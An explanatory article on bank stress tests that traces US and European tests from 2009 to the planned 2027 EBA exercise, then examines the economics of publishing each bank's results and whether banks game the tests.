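Barr now thinks it was a mistake to link the test so directly to capital requirements. In his view, the 2020 reform turned a supervisor's tool into a regulation, which narrowed the facts the Federal Reserve could consider about each bank. He would keep the test and publish each bank's results, but set the buffers by ordinary rules. Most banks without global systemic importance would have a fixed 2.5% buffer, while the largest trading banks would face an additional requirement tied to their trading books. The Federal Reserve could then change its models and add scenarios without changing any bank's requirement.

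Christopher Appel, a staff contact named on the 2025 averaging proposal, has since left for the pressure group Better Markets and takes a similar view. He reportedly called the test an increasingly hollow way to set capital requirements and wanted supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Barr accepts that general rules fit individual banks less well. Deutsche Bank's American arm had a buffer of 11.5% in 2025 because the test projected exceptional losses there. A fixed buffer of 2.5% would not have reflected those losses at all. Barr would handle such cases by giving the bank an individual capital order. That would bring back the kind of case-by-case judgement that banks disliked in CCAR, but for far fewer banks.

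## Why did Europe's first tests pass banks that soon needed rescue, and what changed?

Europe's early tests barely covered the biggest danger of the time, that a euro-area government might default. They also started from loan values that nobody independent had checked. National supervisors vetted their own countries' banks, knowing that their governments would have to pay for any rescue. In 2014 the ECB stress tested banks and also had their loans inspected, which dealt with much of this. In 2016 the EBA stopped passing and failing banks.

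### The tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the first two tests, before the EBA replaced it in 2011. CEBS published only combined results in 2009. In 2010, with investors worried about Greece, EU leaders decided to publish each bank's result too.

| Test | Banks | Pass mark | Failures | Capital shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 22 | No formal mark; all stayed above 6% Tier 1 | 0 | None |
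| 2010 | 91 | 6% Tier 1 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| 2011 | 90 | 5% core Tier 1 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

The 2010 scenario was mild. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), EU output in the scenario stayed flat in the first year and fell by 0.4% in the second. Actual output had fallen by 4.2% in 2009. The banks' combined Tier 1 ratio fell from 10.3% to 9.2% in the test. *EU bank stress tests* (2010), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, observed that the banks' projected income almost exactly offset their losses.

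Investors learned little from the seven failures, which were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece. The German state already owned Hypo Real Estate, the Greek state owned most of the Agricultural Bank, and the Bank of Spain had seized one of the savings banks, Cajasur, two months earlier.

The 2011 test was tougher than its result suggests. It measured banks' Core Tier 1 capital, which is a stricter measure than Tier 1 because it leaves out most hybrids, which are part debt and part equity (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Financial Stability Review*, 2011). On their end-2010 balance sheets, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-wide stress test aggregate report* (2011). But the EBA let banks count capital they raised by the end of April 2011, and they added about €50 billion. Getting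 banks to raise capital before the results was an achievement, though some of the money came from governments.

### The banks that passed

Ireland's two largest banks passed the European stress test in July 2010. In the harshest scenario, Allied Irish Banks ended with a Tier 1 ratio of 6.5% and Bank of Ireland with 7.1%. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue package with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In December the state moved to take control of Allied Irish.

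Allied Irish passed partly because the test counted capital it didn't have yet. Its capital ratio rose from 7.0% to 9.5% in the milder scenario, even though the bank was in the middle of a property crash. CEBS let banks count capital increases they had announced before 1 July, and the Irish regulator had told Allied Irish in March to find €7.4 billion by the end of the year. The test also left out Anglo Irish Bank, which Ireland had nationalised in 2009 and whose losses were a huge burden on the state. The sample had to cover only half of each country's banking sector.

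Dexia, a Franco-Belgian group that lent to local governments, looked much safer. It kept a ratio of 10.9% in the 2010 test. In July 2011, EBA figures showed that both Belgian banks in that year's test ended above 10%, twice the pass mark. That October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion. Belgium, France and Luxembourg also agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

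Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders reduced their lending as they grew more worried about its government bonds. A better solvency test might have shown the losses on the bonds, but not how fast the funding could disappear. The 2010 test did not examine liquidity directly. In the 2011 test's scenario, borrowing became more expensive, but banks could still borrow.

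Spain's problem was property loans. A group of savings banks led by Caja Madrid and Bancaja passed the 2010 test with 6.3%. It became Bankia, narrowly passed again in 2011 and asked the state for €19 billion in May 2012. The following month, Spain sought up to €100 billion from other euro-area countries to support its banks. Another savings bank, Caja de Ahorros del Mediterráneo, belonged to a group that passed comfortably in 2010. The bank failed the 2011 test, and the Bank of Spain took it over a week later.

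A rescue doesn't prove that an earlier test was wrong, since the economy can turn out worse than the scenario. That partly defends the test result for Bankia, which ran into trouble during a second recession. It is a weaker defence of the Irish banks' results, because so many of their losses came from property loans they had made before the test.

### Government bonds that couldn't lose money

Banks keep some government bonds in a trading book, which they value at market prices, and others in a banking book, where they may plan to hold them until maturity. The sovereign shock in the 2010 test cut the value of bonds in the trading book only, by 23.1% for Greek bonds, 14.1% for Portuguese, 12.8% for Irish and 4.7% for German. The BIS noted that banks held the vast majority of their government bonds in the banking book.

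Suppose a bank held €10 billion of Greek bonds, €1 billion in its trading book and €9 billion in its banking book. The test would have cut the value of only the trading-book bonds, by 23.1%, for a loss of €0.23 billion. The same cut to all the bonds would have meant a loss of €2.31 billion.

The lighter treatment is defensible if a bank will hold a bond to maturity and the government will pay in full, because a temporary fall in the bond's price then doesn't matter. But investors feared a default. In March 2012 most private holders of Greek bonds accepted a 53.5% cut in face value, which would have cost the bank in this example €5.35 billion.

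In 2011 the EBA made banks set aside provisions for government bonds in the banking book, but it still didn't assume a default. EBA officials said the scenario was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent one. If the EBA had published a scenario in which Greece defaulted, investors might have taken it as a sign that the EU expected a default, and the test could have made the crisis worse. But leaving it out made the results hard to believe. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks’ Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) reported that a realistic stress on the weaker governments' bonds could add at least €40 billion to the banks' capital needs, 16 times the official shortfall.

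### Who checked the banks, and who would pay

In 2010 national supervisors ran the tests and challenged the banks' figures, while the CEBS secretariat checked the results for consistency. In 2011 the EBA did more, putting the banks through three rounds of submissions, imposing caps in places and changing some results materially. But it still relied on national authorities and the banks to judge earnings, models and the quality of loans.

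National supervisors knew their banks best, but they also had reasons to be lenient. A failed test might reveal that they had missed a problem, and their own finance ministry could have to pay for a rescue. Even supervisors acting in good faith could be influenced by this, because accepting a bank's debatable estimate was easier than challenging it.

The tests also largely accepted the asset values that banks reported. If a property developer couldn't repay, a bank could extend the loan and keep reporting it as sound. The test would then apply a default rate meant for good loans to one that was already bad. A harsher scenario doesn't reliably fix this, because the banks that hide the most bad loans start with the most overstated figures.

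Public support also made the banks' starting capital ratios look healthier. About €160 billion of government support counted as capital at the end of 2010. The EBA calculated that without it, 18 banks would have been below the 5% mark before any stress, with a capital shortfall of about €50 billion.

The lack of common public money was probably the hardest problem to fix. Europe had no equivalent of the US Treasury's 2009 promise, and each government was responsible for supporting its own banks. The BIS reported that some countries had funds in place before the 2010 results and that others said money was available if needed. But a promise from a government struggling to borrow was worth little. Revealing a large capital shortfall in such a country's banks could have started a run, which gave officials another reason not to examine them too closely.

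### Ireland's second test

Ireland tested its banks again in March 2011. This time the central bank hired BlackRock Solutions, part of an American fund manager, to estimate loan losses independently of the banks. The rescue programme had already set aside money to fill any capital shortfall. Banks had to keep a core Tier 1 ratio of 10.5% in the central scenario and 6% in the adverse one.

The central bank told four banks to raise €24 billion. Allied Irish needed €13.3 billion, Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion, Irish Life & Permanent €4.0 billion and the building society EBS €1.5 billion. Eight months earlier, CEBS had found a total shortfall of €3.5 billion across 91 EU banks.

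In the EU-wide test that July, the new capital raised the three Irish banks' combined core Tier 1 ratio at the end of the adverse scenario from −0.1%, based on their end-2010 capital, to 9.8%, according to EBA figures. That summer, private investors agreed to put €1.1 billion into Bank of Ireland.

The outside reviewers had little reason to protect the banks, and officials could publish a frighteningly large figure because they had the money to cover it. It is hard to say which mattered more. Ireland also had no reason left to hide the losses, since it had already needed a rescue by then.

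### The 2011 recapitalisation exercise

By October 2011 the July results had lost most of their credibility, and EU leaders ordered large banks to build up more capital. The EBA told them to reach a core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, with their government bonds valued at September 2011 market prices. For example, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €8.5 billion of core capital and bonds worth €1 billion less than their recorded value would have had €7.5 billion of core capital after the markdown, €1.5 billion short of the required €9 billion.

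In December the EBA put the total shortfall at €114.7 billion, compared with €2.5 billion in July, even though the December exercise had no recession scenario. The shortfall grew because the EBA raised the required capital ratio and counted bond losses that the July test had mostly left out. The December exercise gave investors a more believable figure, but it also pushed banks to raise their ratios during a crisis, when cutting loans could be easier than selling shares.

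### The 2014 comprehensive assessment

In 2012 euro-area leaders agreed to make the ECB the supervisor of their largest banks, and it started on 4 November 2014. Before taking over, it examined 130 banks in what it called a comprehensive assessment. The ECB had a strong motive to find problems early, because it would soon be responsible for any it missed.

The assessment began with an asset quality review, which checked whether banks had valued their assets correctly as of the end of 2013. National supervisors and the ECB picked each bank's riskiest portfolios. Teams that included outside auditors checked the bank's accounting policies and data, then read a sample of loan files and had the property securing the loans revalued. The review covered more than 800 portfolios and about 119,000 borrowers.

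The reviewers then applied their findings to loans they hadn't read. If they checked €1 billion of a €10 billion portfolio and found that provisions were too low by 3% of the loans' value, they might add €300 million in provisions for the whole portfolio, provided the sample was representative. They also checked the models banks used to set provisions for large groups of small loans, and the values of complex trading assets. The result was an adjusted capital ratio, which had to be at least 8%.

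Meanwhile, the banks ran the EBA's stress test, with pass marks of 8% in the baseline scenario and 5.5% in the adverse one. In a final step called the join-up, the ECB combined the two exercises. It lowered each bank's starting capital, and also raised the projected losses where the review had found more bad loans than the bank reported.

Suppose the reviewers find that the imaginary Bank A is missing €4 billion of provisions. Its capital falls from €60 billion to €56 billion, and its starting ratio from 12% to 11.2%. Suppose they also find that its borrowers are weaker than it had estimated, so that 7% of its mortgages default in the scenario instead of 6%, adding €1.6 billion of losses. The bank ends with €39.8 billion of capital and a ratio of 7.7%, one percentage point lower than the 8.7% it would have reported without the review.

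Across the 130 banks, the review cut asset values by about €48 billion and added €136 billion to the loans and other exposures that counted as non-performing. The ECB found 25 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion. Twelve had already covered their shortfalls during 2014, which left 13 with €9.5 billion to raise. Nine of the 25 were Italian, including Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had the largest shortfall. The EBA's wider test, which included banks outside the euro area, found 24 of 123 banks short by €24.2 billion.

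These results were far more convincing than those of 2010, but critics still found gaps. The adverse scenario didn't include deflation in the euro area, although many economists were worried about it. Consumer prices there were slightly lower in December 2014 than a year earlier, two months after the ECB published the results. The pass marks also relied on risk weights and on transitional capital rules, which let banks count some items that the full rules would later exclude. Critics who compared capital with total assets were more worried about some large French and German banks that had passed easily.

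Even a careful review of a bank's loans can go out of date quickly. In 2014, the ECB found almost no remaining capital shortfall at Greek banks. It tested them again in 2015, after a political crisis and months of deposit withdrawals, and found a shortfall of €14.4 billion in the adverse scenario.

### Why the EBA dropped the pass mark

The EBA tested 51 banks in 2016 and set no pass mark. It explained that earlier tests were used to identify banks that needed capital quickly, and that most had since raised it. The new aim was to inform supervisors' regular review of each bank.

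A single pass mark was a crude way to do that. A bank that ended with 5.6% would pass and one with 5.4% would fail, although the models can't measure such a small difference. The same mark also meant different things for banks with different capital requirements. And after Dexia, officials had good reason to avoid announcing that a bank was safe.

Dropping the pass mark made it easier for supervisors to avoid an unpleasant verdict, but the published figures could still show that a bank was very weak. Monte dei Paschi's capital ratio fell below zero in the 2016 test. Banco Popular of Spain ended the same test with a ratio of about 7%, so it would have passed under the 2014 mark. It collapsed in June 2017 after depositors withdrew their money.

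The results now feed into Pillar 2 guidance, the capital a supervisor expects a bank to hold above its binding requirements and buffers. The ECB said in 2021 that it sets this guidance by first putting a bank into one of four groups according to the largest fall in its CET1 ratio, and then picking a figure within that group's range based on the bank's circumstances.

| Largest fall in CET1 ratio | Range for guidance |
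|---|---|
| Less than 3 points | 0% to 1% |
| 3 to less than 6 points | 0.5% to 2% |
| 6 to less than 9 points | 1% to 2.75% |
| 9 points or more | 1.75% to 4.5% |

Bank A's ratio fell by 3.3 points without the review, so its guidance would be between 0.5% and 2%. Adding the fixed 2.5% conservation buffer gives a total of 3% to 4.5%, similar to the 3.8% stress capital buffer that Bank A had under the American rules. A European bank that falls below its guidance faces closer supervision and questions about how it will recover, rather than the automatic limits on payouts that apply under the American rules.

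The European method lets supervisors discount a strange result, but this makes the final figure harder for outsiders to predict. The ECB's overall CET1 requirements and guidance are nearly unchanged on average, at 11.3% of risk-weighted assets for 2027 compared with 11.2% in 2026, according to *EZB*, an article in the Austrian business magazine trend. An average can hide large changes at individual banks, though.

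### Higher losses but a smaller fall in 2025

The 2025 scenario combined geopolitical conflict, trade barriers and supply disruptions with a cumulative 6.3% fall in EU output over three years. The EBA considered it about as severe as the 2023 scenario.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 70 | 64 |
| Credit, market and operational losses | €496 billion | €547 billion |
| Fall in CET1 ratio | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
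| Final CET1 ratio | 10.4% | 12% |

The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the 2025 ratios use transitional versions of new capital rules. Still, figures reported by the journalists Za and Koranyi show that losses rose by about 10%, while capital fell less than in the earlier test. EBA (2025) attributed the smaller fall to higher income, which absorbed more of the losses.

The ECB's results for 96 euro-area banks, including 45 medium-sized ones outside the EBA's sample, show the effect more clearly. According to the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), losses alone would have reduced the combined CET1 ratio by 8.1 points, compared with 7.8 in 2023. But the ratio fell by only about 4 points, compared with 4.8 in 2023. Income and other items therefore offset roughly 4 points of the losses in 2025 and 3 in 2023. Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient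 under adverse stress test scenario* (2025) reported that the ECB attributed the result to stronger profits, higher interest rates and stable asset quality.

As with the American results, this is good news only if the income lasts. In 2025 the EBA centralised the projections for one part of that income, net interest income, instead of leaving them to the banks.

### The 2027 test

The next test will start in late January 2027, with results due in late July. The EBA published the final method on 9 November 2026, according to *Stress tests 2027*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney. The test will use balance sheets from the end of 2026 and run the scenario through 2029. It will still have no pass mark. A new climate module will produce separate results that won't affect the main ones.

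The June 2026 draft closed two of the gaps from the early tests by prescribing losses on government bonds and barring banks from counting capital raised after the starting date. Under EBA rules, a bank that completes a share issue between January and March 2027 must disclose it separately, and the issue does not change the bank's stressed capital ratio.

The test still assumes that banks keep their funding, so a bank like Dexia could do well in it. Europe also still has no equivalent of the American promise in 2009, made in advance, of money to keep weak banks open. The euro area now has a common fund, which banks pay for, but its purpose is to help wind up failing banks.

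## What happens when supervisors publish each bank's results?

When supervisors publish the results, bank share prices move more than usual and investors trade more, so investors evidently learn something from them. It is harder to establish whether publication makes banks safer. In theory, it helps most in a crisis, when investors already distrust every bank. It can do harm in calm times, or when nobody has money ready for the banks that do badly.

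On 24 April 2009, *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009) cited a press report that US regulators were giving banks their results privately that day and had not decided how much to publish in May. Hennessey favoured publication because he thought it carried a small risk of a run and a much larger chance of making markets somewhat better informed. He also doubted that regulators could keep the results secret for ten days.

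### The case for publishing

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, start from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a person making a decision alone is never worse off, on average, with more information. An investor who knows which banks would struggle in a recession can charge them more or refuse to lend. Banks that expect this have a reason to take fewer risks, an effect economists call market discipline.

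In the 1980s, American savings and loan associations lost money on mortgages they had made at fixed interest rates, because the rates they paid depositors rose above what the mortgages earned. If a lender has lent 100 indefinitely at 6% and new loans pay 10%, the old loan is worth only 60. But the associations' accounts kept mortgages at their original value, so the loss showed up slowly, as poor income year after year. Goldstein and Sapra argue that reporting market values would have exposed the problem much earlier and made it cheaper for the government to resolve.

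Publication also puts pressure on supervisors. A supervisor who finds that a bank is short of capital may be tempted to keep quiet and hope the bank recovers. That is harder if outsiders will see the result and ask what the supervisor did about it. Goldstein and Sapra think the 2009 US test may have succeeded largely because it put this pressure on supervisors, who had to say in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it didn't. Publication can have this benefit even if investors learn nothing new about the banks.

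In 2020, the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from an extra analysis of the pandemic. In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure" and that anything less than full transparency risked instability.

### How full disclosure can close a market

Blackwell's theorem assumes a single decision-maker, whereas banks depend on each other and on thousands of creditors. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can destroy insurance, which is now called the Hirshleifer effect. Homeowners can share the risk of fire only while nobody knows whose house will burn. Banks share risks too, for example by keeping deposits with each other that they can withdraw when their own customers want cash. If a supervisor reveals which bank is about to need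 help, the others will no longer insure it.

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models how much a supervisor should reveal. A bank in the model suffers extra damage, such as a run, if its assets end up worth less than a critical amount. It can protect itself by selling its risky assets for a fixed sum. Buyers pay what they expect the assets to be worth, given what the supervisor has published.

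Four imaginary banks each need assets worth at least 100 to avoid damage costing 10. The supervisor estimates that P's assets are worth 120, Q's 95, R's 85 and S's 60. A later shock, which nobody can predict, will add or subtract 50 with equal probability. Any bank that keeps its assets therefore has a 50% chance of ending below 100, and its expected damage is 5. For now, we assume that the banks don't know what their own assets are worth.

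If the supervisor publishes nothing, buyers offer the average value, 90. Selling at that price would certainly leave a bank below 100, so no bank sells. If the supervisor publishes every value, P sells for 120 and is safe, but the other three can't get 100. The supervisor does best by announcing only that P, Q and R belong to a stronger group. Their average value is 100, so buyers pay 100 and all three are safe.

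The last column repeats the exercise with every bank worth 20 more:

| What the supervisor publishes | Total expected damage, bad times | Total expected damage, good times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| P, Q and R in one group, S alone | 5 | 5 |
| Every bank's value | 15 | 5 |

In good times the average is 110, so all four banks can sell as long as nobody can identify S. In bad times the supervisor has to reveal enough for trading to take place, but revealing more than that shuts out banks it could have protected.

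P is worth 20 more than the critical amount, which is enough to cover the shortfalls of Q (5) and R (15) but not that of S (40). When there isn't enough to cover every weak bank, the model ranks them by

chance of falling below the critical amount ÷ expected shortfall.

In the example, this gives 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 for Q, about 0.03 for R and about 0.01 for S. With a different kind of shock, a very weak bank can rank above a slightly weak one, because the slightly weak one would probably survive without help. A bank could then gain by throwing away assets to look weaker, which would make the rule awkward to apply. Goldstein and Leitner also study a version that rules this out.

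The grouping fails if P knows its own value, because P won't sell its assets for 100 when it expects 115 from keeping them (120 less 5 of expected damage). No group that includes P and another bank has an average of 115, and the other three can't reach 100 without P. The supervisor can therefore do no better than full disclosure, which identifies P. But if the damage were 40 instead of 10, P would expect only 100 from keeping its assets and would be willing to join. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify when banks know little more about themselves than investors do, or when the possible damage is large.

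The supervisor in the model also commits to a rule before seeing the results. A real supervisor might be tempted to put S in the stronger group anyway. If buyers suspected this, they would offer 90 and the market would close for everyone. Europe's 2010 test had a similar problem, because 84 of 91 banks passed and investors had good reason to doubt the passes.

The model also leaves out market discipline, because its banks can't choose how risky their assets are. In practice, a bank might take more risk if it expects supervisors to hide it among stronger banks.

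### Runs and overreaction

A depositor deciding whether to withdraw has to guess what other depositors will do. Depositors learn something about the bank from a published figure, and they also know that other depositors have seen it. They may therefore give the figure more weight than its accuracy justifies.

Goldstein and Sapra found evidence for this in Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini's study of lending in Argentina. Until 1998, the country's public credit registry shared information only about borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total. In April that year, the registry announced that it would add 540,000 smaller borrowers. Lenders that already had negative information about one of these borrowers learned nothing new about that borrower from the announcement. They still cut their lending, presumably because they expected other lenders to do the same once the information became public.

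Goldstein and Sapra expect this kind of reaction to be most dangerous for a bank with short-term debt, hard-to-sell assets and many small creditors. They recommend publishing a bank's result only when it is as precise as possible, and announcing the remedy along with any bad news. A bank that is solvent but short of cash, for example, should already have access to a loan when its result comes out.

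*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, instead models what banks tell examiners, and finds that disclosure is best when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate. To get honest answers in private, regulators must go easy on banks that admit to problems, and creditors charge those banks more because of that leniency. Regulators who publish results have to spend more on monitoring, and they set capital requirements too high because they respond less closely to each bank's risks. The two papers' recommendations conflict because they address different problems, and supervisors face both.

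The effect of publishing results on runs, like its effect on risk-sharing, depends on the state of the economy. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model by Bouvard, Chaigneau and De Motta in which creditors who know nothing about individual banks judge them all by the state of the system. These creditors leave their money in during good times, so publishing results can only start runs on weak banks. In bad times they run on every bank, and publishing results saves the strong ones.

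If supervisors published only in a crisis, as this seems to imply they should, the decision to publish would itself be alarming. A supervisor who knew the system was in trouble might stay silent to avoid revealing it, just when creditors most need the results. A fixed timetable avoids this problem. The Dodd-Frank Act requires annual publication, so investors can't infer from the release of results each June how worried the Federal Reserve is. But a fixed timetable also means publishing in good times, when, according to the theory, publication is less useful.

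### Why a rescue fund makes publication safer

Faria e Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2014) studied how a government's finances affect how much it can safely reveal. Their title, *Runs versus Lemons*, refers to two dangers. Economists use "lemons" to mean bad goods that buyers can't tell from good ones. Suppose eight banks each want to sell loans worth 100 and two each want to sell loans worth 50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 90. The sound banks refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only the bad loans on offer. Publishing the results lets the sound banks sell for 100, but it may cause a run on the other two, with creditors rushing to withdraw their money.

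A government with enough money can publish the results and guarantee the two weak banks. A government without it may have to withhold the results and leave the market frozen. The richer government can end up spending less, because publishing the results can save it from having to support the sound banks too. As an invented example, suppose that guaranteeing each weak bank costs 10, for a total of 20. If the poorer government hides the results and has to subsidise all ten banks by 3 each to get the market moving, it spends 30.

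The 2009 US test fits this account well. The Treasury had promised to supply capital if needed, a promise Bernanke of the Federal Reserve described as a bridge to private capital. When supervisors announced that ten banks needed more capital, creditors therefore knew where it could come from. No bank took up the offer, so the promise itself cost the Treasury little.

Europe's supervisors had no such promise to rely on in 2010. They published each bank's result, but their test was too mild to separate strong banks from weak ones, roughly as the model predicts for governments short of money.

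Ireland's frank test of March 2011 fits the theory. Its own finances were in a terrible state, but the EU and the International Monetary Fund had already put up the money. The money can come from outside the country, as long as creditors believe it is there. These cases don't prove the theory, since they also differed in who ran the test and how honestly banks had valued their loans. But together they make it hard to recommend publishing frank results without a plan for the banks that do badly.

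### What share prices can show

An ordinary event study averages the unexpected movements in banks' share prices when results come out, which can hide a strong reaction. Suppose two banks do better than investors expected and their shares rise by 3%, while two do worse and their shares fall by 3%. The average is zero, although investors have changed their minds about all four banks.

In *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) dealt with this by measuring the size of each price movement and ignoring its direction. In the example, the average becomes 3%. They found significantly larger unexpected price movements and unusually heavy trading when the Federal Reserve published stress test information. The reaction seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. Investors also appeared to learn something from the results about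 the state of the banking industry as a whole.

These findings extend Peristiani, Morgan and Savino's work on the 2009 test. In a later blog post for the New York Fed, Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller concluded that the disclosures were still providing new information. Goldstein and Leitner cite Petrella and Resti's 2013 study of the 2011 European test as further evidence that stress tests inform investors and move prices. The 2011 test had serious flaws, so even a flawed test can give investors new information.

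An average that ignores the direction of price moves can never be negative, so it has to be compared with the average on a quiet day. If bank shares typically move up or down by 1% on a quiet day, a 3% average is only two percentage points above normal. Even that difference could have another cause, such as economic news on the same day.

Trading volume differs from price changes because it also reflects how much investors disagree. If every investor agrees that a bank is worth 5% less, its price can fall with little trading. If half think the result is good and half think it is bad, they may trade heavily while the price hardly moves. Heavy trading can therefore mean that the results were informative or that they were confusing.

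Neither measure shows what investors learned. An American bank's shares may rise because investors expect a lower capital requirement and a larger dividend, even if they have learned nothing about its loans. The Federal Reserve normally asks banks to wait two business days after the results before announcing their payout plans and preliminary capital buffers, which gives researchers a short period to study the reaction to the results alone. But investors can work out much of what the banks will announce from the results. The June 2026 results would be a better case to study, because the Federal Reserve had already frozen the buffers until 2027.

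Price movements also cannot show that investors reacted correctly, or that the reaction did any good. A badly designed test could move prices by making a weak bank look strong. Goldstein and Leitner point out that governments often announce other measures at the same time, as the United States did in 2009.

### Do investors stop doing their own research?

Investors spend money researching banks because they can profit from knowing something before others do. If a supervisor is about to publish the same information, the research is worth less. Investors could then do less of it, making bank share prices less informative for supervisors, who watch them for warnings. In November 2008, Citigroup's share price collapsed, and within days the government had promised the bank another $20 billion of capital, as well as guarantees linked to a pool of up to $306 billion of its assets. Goldstein and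 Sapra think the share price influenced that decision.

Published results also remove some of the risk of owning bank shares, which may make investors more willing to trade on whatever else they know. Whether this outweighs the discouraging effect on investors' own research depends on what the supervisor publishes. Loss estimates based on confidential loan data shouldn't discourage much research, because investors couldn't have produced them anyway. Publishing information that analysts already collect and trade on is more likely to discourage it.

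Flannery and colleagues found no evidence that US disclosures had reduced private research. Heitz and Wheeler, in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures*, still call whether they do an open empirical question. It is hard to answer because nobody can observe the research that investors would have done if the Federal Reserve had published nothing.

### What supervisors publish and what they keep private

The Federal Reserve publishes detailed results for each bank. In 2013 it released four projected capital ratios for each of 18 banks, along with projected income and losses on seven types of loan. The 2026 report covers capital ratios, revenues, expenses and losses for each of 32 banks. An investor who thinks the Federal Reserve's projected loss rate for credit cards is too low can raise it and recalculate the result.

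Goldstein and Sapra still prefer supervisors to publish only combined results when the aim is to protect the financial system as a whole. Errors about individual banks partly cancel out in a total, and publishing a total can't start a run on any one bank. But investors can't use a total to discipline a particular bank. If supervisors do publish each bank's result, Goldstein and Sapra want them to add details of the bank's risks, which Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests how much do we need to know* lists as its exposures by type of asset, country and maturity.

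In Europe, CEBS moved from combined figures to individual results in 2010. The EBA still publishes individual results but no longer sets a pass mark, so investors have to decide which banks look weak. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise was closer to what Goldstein and Sapra recommend, because it didn't judge individual firms.

The Federal Reserve keeps some information about individual banks secret. American examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 for its overall condition. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results but did not name the banks that borrowed from its special lending facilities. Publishing those names could have discouraged banks from borrowing when they needed to.

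Publication has also been easier in recent years because the results were good. Every bank in the 2026 test stayed above its minimum capital requirements, so creditors had little reason to run. The theory mainly concerns what happens when a large bank does badly, and the Federal Reserve has not had to publish such a result during a banking panic since 2009.

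## Do banks game the tests?

Some banks have gamed the tests, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. Researchers have found that European banks' models changed between 2014 and 2016 in ways that kept projected losses down. In the United States, some banks bought cheap protection against the kind of recession the test assumes. But critics sometimes treat predictable results, or banks' efforts to become safer, as signs of gaming.

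Suppose Bank A wants a better result next year. It could sell 50 billion of business loans for good, which would really reduce its risk. It could instead sell them on 30 December and buy them back in January so that the test doesn't include them, which is known as window dressing. It could also keep the loans and, where the rules allow, switch to a model that projects smaller losses on them. If it did nothing, it would probably get much the same result as last year, and any analyst could have predicted that result.

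These cases can look alike in the published results, but different evidence would point to each:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The bank has hardly changed | Its loans, the scenario and the models are similar from year to year |
| Window dressing | Its balance sheet changes just before the test date and changes back soon after, while untested banks show no such pattern |
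| A convenient model or hedge | Projected losses fall for the same loans and scenario, but actual losses would not |
| Lower risk | The change lasts, and the bank loses less when the economy weakens |

Because severe recessions are rare, most of the evidence is indirect.

### How predictable are the results?

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the projected dollar losses on each type of loan at 18 large American banks in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. The correlation between these losses was 0.96 for 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 for 2013 and 2014, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

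Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because big banks lose more dollars than small ones every year. Take three imaginary banks:

| Loans, $ billion | Loss rate, year 1 | Loss rate, year 2 | Loss, year 1, $ billion | Loss, year 2, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 6% | 8% | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 8% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The correlation between the two years' dollar losses is almost exactly 1, but the correlation between their loss rates is −0.5. An investor who used the first year's results to judge which bank would have the riskiest loans in the second would have been misled.

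Glasserman and Tangirala also calculated the correlations for loss rates, which are much lower for some types of loan:

| Type of loan | 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Loans to companies | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

One figure strongly affects the last row. In 2013 the Federal Reserve projected losses of 49.8% on Goldman Sachs's loans to companies, although the portfolio was so small that this came to only $1.4 billion. Without that figure, the correlations for all types together are 0.84 and 0.90. The results were therefore fairly predictable, and more so in the second comparison, though two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

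The similarity between a bank's results in different scenarios in the same year is more surprising. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for an "adverse" scenario and a "severely adverse" one. Each gave the paths of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt banks in different ways. But a bank's loss rates in one scenario were almost a straight-line function of its loss rates in the other. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario across all seven types of loan. Glasserman and Tangirala suspected that this pattern came from the testing process, since real losses would probably not rise so uniformly.

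A bank's loans change slowly, so if the scenario and models also change little, a result very different from the last one would suggest that something was wrong with the test. Glasserman and Tangirala accept this, but they worry that real crises are less predictable, and that a bank that knows what the test will penalise can take risks that the test doesn't detect. Predictable results make gaming easier, but they aren't evidence that a bank has done it.

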